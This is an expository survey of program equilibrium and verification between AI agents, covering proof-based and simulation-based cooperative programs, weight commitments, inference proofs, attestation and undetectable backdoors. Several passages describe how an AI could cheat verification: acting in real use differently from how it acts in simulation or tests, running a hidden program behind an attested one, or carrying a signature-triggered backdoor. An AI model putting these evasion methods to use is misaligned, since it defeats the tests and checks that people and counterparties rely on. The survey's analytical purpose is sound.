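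The numbers matter when the best plan involves chance. Kalai and colleagues give a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. Fighting is the dominant action, but a fair coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each player 5 on average. The devices can simulate this toss by adding the two submitted numbers and dropping the whole part. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. A could relinquish if the result is below 0.5, and B could relinquish otherwise. If B picks its number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random whatever A submits, so A cannot bias the toss. Each player must pick its number without seeing the other's. Kalai and colleagues note that cryptography could replace sealed envelopes here,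 and a cryptographic commitment scheme would serve this purpose.

Tennenholtz's earlier folk theorem for program equilibrium covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, so it leaves out arrangements like this shared coin toss.

The commitment folk theorem shows that conditional commitments are powerful enough to sustain cooperation, but it assumes much of what the other premises have to establish. It assumes that each device can condition on the other player's actual device, which requires some way of observing that device. It also assumes that each device determines its owner's action, so a player cannot choose a cooperative device and then defect. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. They also report that economists disagree about whether delegating to an agent can change the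 outcome of a game when the other side cannot observe the delegation.

### Searching for a proof

A program can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own if it looks for a proof that they will cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) used this idea to build programs that cooperate with one another but never with a program that defects against them. These are the modal agents that Hotz mentioned after his debate with Yudkowsky. They need unlimited computing resources, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The original result therefore did not cover any program a computer could run.

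Andrew Critch closed much of this gap in 2019 by limiting the length of the proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies his result to a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches every text up to a fixed limit of *k* characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search always ends because there are finitely many such texts.

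If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates. A player who submits a different program against DUPOC can therefore get at most 2. If that program defects, DUPOC defects too and the player gets 1.

The budget has to be large enough to hold the relevant proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove that a program which always defects will defect. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are plenty.

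When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if their budget is large enough. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Such a proof would seemingly have to show that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on forever, which would not fit in any budget. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

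### Why DUPOC cooperates with itself

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *P*, if a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself.

Let *C* be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself". The argument for mutual cooperation is short:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *C* within the budget. Each copy would find it and cooperate, so *C* would be true.
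2. That reasoning uses only DUPOC's code, so the proof system can carry it out. The system can therefore prove "if *C* is provable within the budget, then *C* is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *C*. Critch's bounded version of the theorem guarantees that for a large enough *k*, some proof of *C* fits within *k* characters.
4. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem does the surprising part, in the third step. Its proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Call the sentence *S*, and let it read "if *S* is provable, then *C* is true". Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences in arithmetic. Leaving the budget aside, the proof goes like this:

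1. Suppose *S* is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "*S* is provable".
2. *S* itself reads "if *S* is provable, then *C* is true". Putting this together with the statement "*S* is provable" gives a proof of *C*.
3. If *C* is provable, then *C* is true, because of how DUPOC works.
4. So if *S* is provable, then *C* is true. This is exactly the sentence *S*, and the system has now proved it without assuming it.
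5. Since *S* is provable, *C* is true.

The bounded version requires counting the characters that each of these steps adds. It shows that the argument works for every budget above some threshold, but does not calculate the threshold.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when the budget is large, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The argument is the same as before with the actions swapped, because finding a proof of mutual defection would now make both programs defect. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that human institutions should adopt policies like DUPOC's before they open their inner workings to each other.

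### Practical limits of proof search

Searching for a proof by going through texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. This supports Hotz's point about limited time, but a better search order can make the search much faster. If both copies of DUPOC tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The right proof depends on how each program is written, so a practical version would need a search method that adapts to those details. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed building a version that runs on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

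DUPOC also cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will, so it may defect against a program that always cooperates but whose code is too tangled to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. This is Hotz's objection about inscrutable weights, and a short program written for the game largely avoids it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language models can already read and write such programs to some extent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters where formal proof is out of reach.

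### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, but their proof checker distinguishes the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", so an argument from symmetry does not quite work.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system has one symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions throughout the programs' code turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC.

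Suppose DUPOC plays CUPOD and both have the same budget. Swapping the actions in both programs turns each program into the other, so the game is still DUPOC against CUPOD, with the players' seats exchanged. The same searches succeed as before, so each player now takes the opposite action. If both programs had originally cooperated, both would now defect, which is a contradiction because the same two programs are playing. Mutual defection leads to the same contradiction. So for every budget, one program cooperates and the other defects, and DUPOC must be the defector because no opponent can exploit it.

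Under the payoffs from the game with the caps, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it, so cooperating only with cooperators does not mean cooperating with all of them. CUPOD cooperates only because its search for a proof fails. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove within its budget that CUPOD cooperates, and the theorem implies that no such proof exists. In general, a proof that a search of a given length fails can be longer than the search allows.

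Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months, working from definitions and statements that the researchers had designed. Because Lean checks the proofs, a sceptical reader can concentrate on ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean.

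The formalisation also strengthens the earlier results. Critch and colleagues assumed that the work needed to check a proof inside the proof system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the work grows as a power of the length, and show that it suffices for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. DUPOC's cooperation with itself therefore no longer depends on the earlier assumption.

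They also found a mistake in an example from Critch and colleagues, who had considered a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. In the example, this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but with a large budget it defects against every program. If the program can prove that it defects, it can also prove "if I cooperate, the other defects", because the "if" part is false, and so it defects. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Specialists got this wrong, which suggests that an AI should not rely on an informal reading of even a very short program.

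Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings of the 12 programs they studied. The other 9 depend on the open question of whether the proof system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of length up to *n* ends in a contradiction.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to do better than DUPOC against a program that always cooperates. DUPOC cooperates with such a program and gets 2, when defecting would have got it 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. With unlimited resources, two copies of PrudentBot cooperate. With a limited budget, they cooperate if certain proofs about failed searches fit within the budget, and otherwise they defect. Hotz's doubt about extending the results for modal agents to ordinary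 programs is therefore partly justified for PrudentBot, though not for DUPOC.

### Simulating the other program

A program can also find out what the other one does by running it. If both programs did this, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates with some small probability *e* without running the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

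When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations stops with "cooperate" with probability *e* and otherwise starts another simulation. The probability that the chain is still going after *n* programs is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of programs in the chain is 1/*e*. If *e* is 0.1, the average is 10 programs, and only about one chain in 200 goes past 50. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

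A player might still do better by submitting a program that sometimes defects. Suppose B uses Oesterheld's program and A submits one that cooperates with probability *p*. B's program cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise copies A's, so it cooperates with probability

*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*.

In the game with the caps, A gains 2 whenever B cooperates and 1 whenever A itself defects. A's average payoff is therefore

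2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

If *e* is less than 1/2, A's expected payoff rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. If *e* is exactly 1/2, A gets 2 whatever it does. If *e* is more than 1/2, A does best by always defecting, because B's program then cooperates too often regardless of what A submits. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium when *e* is above 0 and at most 1/2. This limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3, for payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

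Unlike DUPOC, this program can lose to a defector. Against a program that always defects, it gets on average 1 − *e* and the defector gets 1 + 2*e*. If *e* is 0.1, they get 0.9 and 1.2. A smaller *e* reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer.

Simulation works even on programs that nobody understands, which is a great practical advantage. It needs to run the other program, not prove anything about it, so it could in principle handle a neural network. But the other program must behave the same way in the simulation as in the real game. In the model it always does, because it receives the same inputs in both cases. An AI that could tell the difference, perhaps from a clock or a network connection, could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly warn that tests of AI systems deter bad behaviour only if the systems cannot distinguish the tests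 from real use.

### Mixing methods

Two AIs might submit different kinds of conditional program. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the simulation program and DUPOC cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The simulation program then cooperates too, since it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. So, again, the program cooperates if there is a proof that it does, and Löb's theorem shows that there is one. PrudentBot can also achieve mutual cooperation with these programs if its requirement that the other program punish defectors allows for the simulation program's occasional unconditional cooperation.

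The exact-copy program defects against all of the others because their text is different, and they defect in response, except that the simulation program occasionally cooperates. Players who can't agree on an exact text beforehand therefore have good reason to use a program based on proof or simulation instead.

### Where simulation falls short

Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three players. If each program has to simulate both of the others, one simulation starts two more, those start four, and the simulations can multiply faster than the random stops end them. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if a program runs both simulations with probability 1 − *e*, and *e* is less than 1/2, the process finishes with probability at most *e*/(1 − *e*). For *e* = 0.1 that is 1/9, so the programs never reach a decision at least eight times out of nine.

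Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent keeps the process finite and works in some games, but it fails in games where a player has to punish the right opponent. If A simulates B and finds that B defects, A cannot tell whether B defected first or was punishing C.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been. It then simulates all the programs in those rounds, giving each simulation a shortened sequence so that it has fewer earlier rounds to simulate. This guarantees that the process ends. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the programs need to store and reuse the results, because otherwise the average running time is infinite when *e* is small. These programs can achieve any payoffs that the game allows, including those that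 require the players to coordinate their random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to if they acted independently.

Some cooperative outcomes cannot be achieved without a shared sequence. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves the other two with nothing. Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

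Both of the other pirates must hire lawyers at the same time to deter a defector. But a pirate's program can choose to defect on just some of its random draws, and the other two programs, which draw separately, will not always both detect this. The defector can gain 4 whenever one of them misses it, and loses only 1 when both catch it. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about one another only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. The result assumes that a program can't punish the others by running forever.

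This limitation does not affect the game with the caps. Handing over a cap lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does, so each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and one that depends on the other's. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, simulation-based programs that make their own random draws can still reach any outcome that gives every player a higher payoff than the others could limit it to, as long as the outcome does not require coordinated randomness.

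## Proving to another AI which program is running

A program that compares, analyses or runs its opponent's code must be given the right code. If A can give B a copy of DUPOC while another program chooses A's action, B's own DUPOC finds its proof, cooperates, and ends up with no cap. The verification premise therefore requires good evidence of which program will choose A's action.

That evidence has several parts, and a tool that supplies one may be no help with another. Suppose A is an AI built on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. B could ask A to establish any of four claims:

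| Claim | Tools that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| These weights exist, and A has fixed them | Commitment schemes, proofs about training | What the weights do |
| This output came from these weights | Cryptographic proofs, trusted execution environments, re-execution | Whether A acts on the output |
| This machine runs nothing else that matters | Attestation, for one protected area of one machine | A's other machines |
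| This program will behave cooperatively | Proof, for short programs; testing, for neural networks | Inputs that nobody tested |

### Fixing the weights

A can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed, in which this hash is a Merkle root. A computer hashes each block of weights, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one hash remains. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the root and identify the model that A committed to.

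A commitment to secret weights needs random numbers, as the sealed word "cooperate" did. Developers often round weights to a few possible values, so without the random numbers an auditor could guess the weights and check each guess against the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models, mixes a fresh random number into the commitment to each row of weights. The auditor then learns one agreed value about the model and nothing about its weights or training data.

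A commitment to secret weights shows only that A has fixed some weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a company can cheat even if it publishes its model's architecture (the number and size of its layers), commits to secret weights, and proves that each answer came from them. The company declares a large architecture and hides a small model inside it. Some of the declared layers pass their input through unchanged, and others use only a small part of their width. The proofs are valid because the hollow model does produce those answers, but the company has done only the small model's computation.

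Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system has no flaw here. It ties an answer to the committed weights, not to any outside reference. If A claims to be a particular well-known model, a commitment of the right size and shape doesn't confirm this. B needs to match the commitment to a public model, or to one examined by an auditor B trusts.

### Tying an output to the weights

Someone who has the weights, the input and the random seed can run the network again and compare results. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware, so some methods compare statistical fingerprints of the intermediate values instead. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a company with secret weights can use neither method, because both require the weights. Rival AIs would often lack access to each other's weights too.

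Identifying a program from its answers alone is less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to catch a company that secretly swaps one model for another. Statistical tests were much weaker when the company swapped models on only a random portion of requests, and a company could easily evade tests that used known questions by recognising those questions. No software method available at the time worked reliably against a determined company, and trusted execution environments gave the strongest assurance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also describes audits based only on a model's output or style as often not very robust.

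Cryptographic proofs have since filled much of this gap, though they take far more computation than running the model. Sable proves that committed weights produced an exact sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model outputs) from a given prompt. To make this possible, the model runs in whole-number arithmetic with fixed rules for every rounding and random choice. The proof covers each token and the decision to stop. It isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends the current version for public weights and for auditors. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, but by default it checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow a given text.

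Song's system hides the weights too and works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but it checks only a random sample of the computation. It is designed to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, since that substitution would corrupt nearly every part of the computation. By default, it tolerates violations in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. Song explicitly says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

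Small changes are exactly what B has to worry about, because A's decision may depend on a single word. The default settings draw 105 samples from each of three pools. Suppose 105 random checks fall on a reply of 1,000 tokens, and A has altered only the token that says whether it will cooperate. The checks find the alteration with probability

1 − 0.999^105,

which is about 10%. A proof of that one token would be worth more to B than a proof of nearly everything else.

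Secure multi-party computation also assures its participants that the output came from whatever weights A entered. The function can tie those weights to an earlier commitment by hashing them and stopping if the hash doesn't match. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that neither secure computation nor homomorphic encryption gives outsiders a guarantee they can check. A court or a third AI would need a separate proof.

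### The program behind the program

A can still cheat by committing to a cooperative program, proving that the program outputs "cooperate", and then acting through a different one. A proof about a computation can't rule this out. According to Song, the proof guarantees that A has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor did what. A can produce that record on one machine while the software that controls its cap runs on another.

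When A sends B its source code, B can read it but has no way to know whether A is running it. In online discussions after the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky, some participants called this the "trusting trust" problem and considered it the crux. The name comes from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, that secretly inserts a backdoor into some of the programs it translates and copies the code that does this into new versions of itself. Someone could read the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

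Questions and answers alone cannot prove to B which program is making the decisions, however many questions B asks. An altered AI could keep an unaltered copy of itself in a container and pass the questions on to it. The copy would answer correctly while the altered AI made the decisions. The same method would defeat the suggestion that two AIs from the same developer could recognise each other by a secret that both contain.

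Most participants who thought the problem was solvable looked to attestation, which phones already use. An AI on similar hardware could show B a signed hash of its weights but couldn't forge one, though both sides would have to trust whoever built the hardware.

Another proposal relies on timing instead of a manufacturer's key. For example, B writes a program that takes 10 seconds on a known type of processor and at least 20 seconds on the fastest machine that could simulate that processor. If A returns the right answer after 10.5 seconds, B can conclude that the program ran directly on the processor, with no other software in between to tamper with it. This works only if B knows A's hardware in great detail and A has no chips faster than B thinks.

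Both methods identify what is running in one place. Neither can show that A has no second machine, or that A didn't set up other equipment before the check began. To rule out anything else that matters, B would have to inspect everything A controls. It is more realistic to prove a narrower claim, such as that only the attested program holds the key to the box containing A's cap.

### Small negotiators in a closed arena

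Others in the same discussions preferred to have each AI stay outside and submit only a small program, which they called a negotiator. A closed arena would run the negotiators against each other and reveal only the verdict, so neither AI would have to show the other its negotiator. The AIs would also have a reason to submit simple negotiators, since one like DUPOC defects against code it can't analyse.

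The AIs could play the game under secure multi-party computation. They first agree on a maximum program length and number of steps, because the protocol needs a circuit of fixed size. Each then splits its negotiator's code into shares. The machines running the protocol run each negotiator with the other's code as input, count any program that runs out of steps as defecting, and reveal the two resulting actions.

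Inside the arena, A can't show one program and run another, because the code that B's negotiator reads and the code that the machines execute for A come from the same shares. B therefore doesn't need attestation from A's hardware. If the protocol tolerates a dishonest majority, B has to trust only its own machine, although Thompson's point still applies there, since B's compiler or chips could be corrupt.

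A verdict can reveal much about the other side's code. If B submitted the exact-copy program and the verdict is mutual cooperation, B knows A's entire program. If B submitted DUPOC instead, it learns only that A's program provably cooperates. An AI that could keep submitting new negotiators could learn a little more from each verdict, so the arena should accept only one submission from each side.

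Critics in the discussion replied that an AI would send a negotiator that knows nothing of its real aims, use it to win as many concessions as possible, and defect later. The proposal doesn't prevent this. Its defenders accepted that the two sides need some reason to expect each other to obey the verdict, which the control premise covers. They claimed only that once that expectation exists, secret code, lies about code and inscrutable weights are no longer obstacles, and they are right for a single decision like the one about the caps.

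A small negotiator is harder to write for a more complex problem. A negotiator that has to divide resources needs to know what they are worth to each side, and the arena can't check whether A has supplied true figures. If the AIs expect to deal with each other for years in situations they can't list in advance, a short program won't cover every situation. The negotiator would then have to consult a neural network, or B would have to judge A itself. Either way, B has to predict what a large network will do.

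### Why known weights can hide unknown behaviour

Suppose A gives B its weights and proves that they are the ones running. B can test the network on as many inputs as it likes and may still miss an input that makes the network defect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some networks, more testing is not enough to solve this problem. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

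One method of adding hidden behavior works on any model. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. An AI altered this way could cooperate on every input that B tries and defect when it receives a message that its owner has signed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, B couldn't find an input that revealed the difference, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the signed messages wouldn't help B make new ones.

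This guarantee holds against someone who can only query the model. A reader of the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have another method that withstands such a reader, but only for certain simple kinds of network. One of these computes features of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random numbers, *b* is a random offset and *g*·*x* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The network adds up the features with weights learned in training and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

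The attacker chooses a secret list *k* and picks each *g* so that *g*·*k* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every feature by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If *g*·*k* is 3.5, adding *k* changes the feature to cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. The total of the features therefore changes sign too, and the network reverses its answer.

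The attacker otherwise trains the network honestly on the agreed data. Detecting the backdoor would require telling the chosen lists from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

Two papers from 2026 extend these results. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the cosine version with ordinary scientific software, and its statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and altered models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) hides backdoors in the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice. Its proof assumes that a certain statistical detection problem is hard, and it compares the altered network with a version of the original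 that has random noise added.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed how to hide a backdoor without any such assumption. In a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, the altered and honest weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The key lets its holder find, for any input, a very different input that gets nearly the same output, which is a more limited power than choosing the output. The paper also reports that in the cosine version, an attacker without the key can manipulate the network at least as effectively as one with it.

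None of these results gives a practical way to hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who has its weights. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the existing theory for language models relies on a very powerful form of code scrambling that is far too slow to use, and that in this theory even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled code.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the other direction, for attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. In this setting, training the network is a way of learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

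Experiments on four language models were consistent with this account. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Kaneko's result is reassuring about outsiders who corrupt training data, but it is less useful to B, because an AI that wanted to deceive B might control the weights and the randomness of training as well as the labels, and B might have no examples of the trigger.

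B could instead ask for evidence of how the network was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest proving that training followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers supplied by the verifier or generated by a joint coin toss. This blocks the cosine backdoor, which depends on choosing those numbers. Two AIs could use this method to train a new agent together and let it play for both of them. For an AI that already exists, B may also distrust the developer's choices of data and method, and Goldwasser and colleagues say this case is considerably harder.

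Running the network inside the arena helps in a different way, because a trigger has no effect unless it reaches the network. If both sides commit to their weights first and a joint protocol then fixes the inputs, neither owner can insert a signed message. But any information an owner can supply later could carry a trigger, and in the bank's case a few digits were enough.

### What partial information can support

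B will usually know something about A's program, but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but different programs can produce the same one. For instance, if B can see only which company made A, every program from that company produces the same belief.

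Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its action without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on receiving that belief. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises its choice of program, are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game.

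Suppose both programs cooperate in the game with the caps. A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any outcome that a player would want to leave in the original game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing.

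In this game, undetectable deviations by one side are enough to prevent mutual cooperation. If A can deviate undetectably, it will always replace a cooperative program with a defecting lookalike, so A defects in every pure equilibrium. B then does best to defect too.

The theorem shows that what B knows about A is useful only if A can't switch to defection while keeping all of it true. B doesn't have to identify A's program exactly to meet this condition. But even knowing A's size, developer, training data and the hash of its weights doesn't help B if A can change its action without changing any of them.

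Requiring a higher probability of cooperation doesn't help an AI whose evidence can't distinguish a cooperative program from a defecting one. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DUPOC so that it tries to prove, for each program its opponent might be, that the program will cooperate. It then cooperates if the programs for which it finds a proof have a total probability at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose B uses this version, and its evidence always leads it to assign 90% probability to a cooperative program and 10% to a defecting lookalike, whichever one A submits. If the threshold is 80%, B cooperates with both, so A submits the defecting program. If the threshold is 95%, B defects against both, so A has no reason to cooperate.

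### How reliable a check has to be

Between perfect sight and none, B may have a check that catches some defectors. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates unless its check raises an alarm about the other side. If A submits a defecting program instead, B's check catches it with probability *p*, and B then defects. A gets 1 if B catches it and 3 if not, for an average of

*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

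Cooperating gives A a payoff of 2, so A has no reason to defect when *p* is at least 1/2. Defecting gives an average of 1.8 at *p* = 0.6, but 2.2 at *p* = 0.4, so cooperation breaks down at the lower value.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a lone defector could get 100 instead of 3, its average would be *p* + 100(1 − *p*), and *p* would have to be at least 98/99. A check that is good enough for caps may therefore not be good enough for something an AI wants badly.

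A single noisy number can be enough to reach the threshold. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy that cooperates if the difference it observes between the two policies is no greater than its limit. The observed difference is the gap between the two limits plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both limits are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its limit to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so A defects when its random amount is above 0.8, or 20% of the time, and B defects when its random amount is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. Using the payoffs from the game with the caps, A gains an average of 0.2 from its own defections and loses an average of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from B's. A breaks even because B defects half as often as A does, which is the same threshold of 1/2.

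The number must measure how the two policies make this particular decision, and both sides must be able to trust it. If the number always takes the same value, the game has only its original equilibria.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Suppose each side's check wrongly flags a cooperative program with probability *f*, independently of the other side's. A player gains 2 whenever the other cooperates and 1 whenever it defects itself. An honest A gets B's cooperation with probability 1 − *f* and defects because of its own false alarm with probability *f*, so it averages

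2(1 − *f*) + *f* = 2 − *f*.

A defector still averages 3 − 2*p*, so honesty is at least as good when 2 − *f* ≥ 3 − 2*p*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ (1 + *f*)/2.

| False-alarm rate *f* | Lowest *p* that sustains cooperation | Honest player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

B therefore can't make up for a poor check by raising the alarm more readily, unless the extra alarms catch many more defectors than honest programs. If a defector can perfectly imitate an honest program, the check flags both equally often, so *p* equals *f*. The condition then holds only when *f* is 1, which means both sides always raise the alarm and defect. This agrees with the theorem about undetectable deviations.

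The backdoor detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested show how demanding the condition is. Their average advantage over random guessing was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means a detector cannot tell altered image classifiers from clean ones. If *p* were only 0.12 above *f* for B's check, cooperation would require *f* to be at least 0.76. Honest players would then average at most 1.24, compared with the 1 they could get by always defecting.

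## The cost and strength of the cryptography

Comparing two short programs under encryption takes less than a second, but running two large neural networks the same way can take days. In both cases, the protection depends on assumptions about mathematics, hardware or other people, and events in 2025 and 2026 weakened some of those assumptions.

### Measured costs for language models

Four sets of measurements from 2026 show the scale of the costs. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, a model with about 340 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it, under secure computation between two servers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters under fully homomorphic encryption. Solberg timed Sable's proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential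 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured language models in a trusted execution environment on GPUs, the processors that run most large models.

| | Model and task | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computation (*FuseFSS*) | BERT-large, 128 tokens | Two GPUs, one per party | 3.0 s | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of prepared keys |
| Homomorphic encryption (Fan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 366 s | Encrypted input and output, plus keys |
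| Proof of inference (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s, on top of running the model | A 141 MB proof |
| TEE (Asad and Grunseid) | Language models | B200 GPUs and Intel processors | 1–3% lower throughput | An attestation |

The 366 seconds cover a single pass through the network, which produces one new token. Repeating the whole pass for each token of a 1,000-token answer would take more than four days. Systems such as *Cachemir* (2026) reduce this time by storing and reusing intermediate results from earlier tokens.

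Proofs have improved the most. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proofs added an overhead of 10 to 20 times, but two years later they were still prohibitively slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable generates its proof in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token, for a model more than four times as large. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

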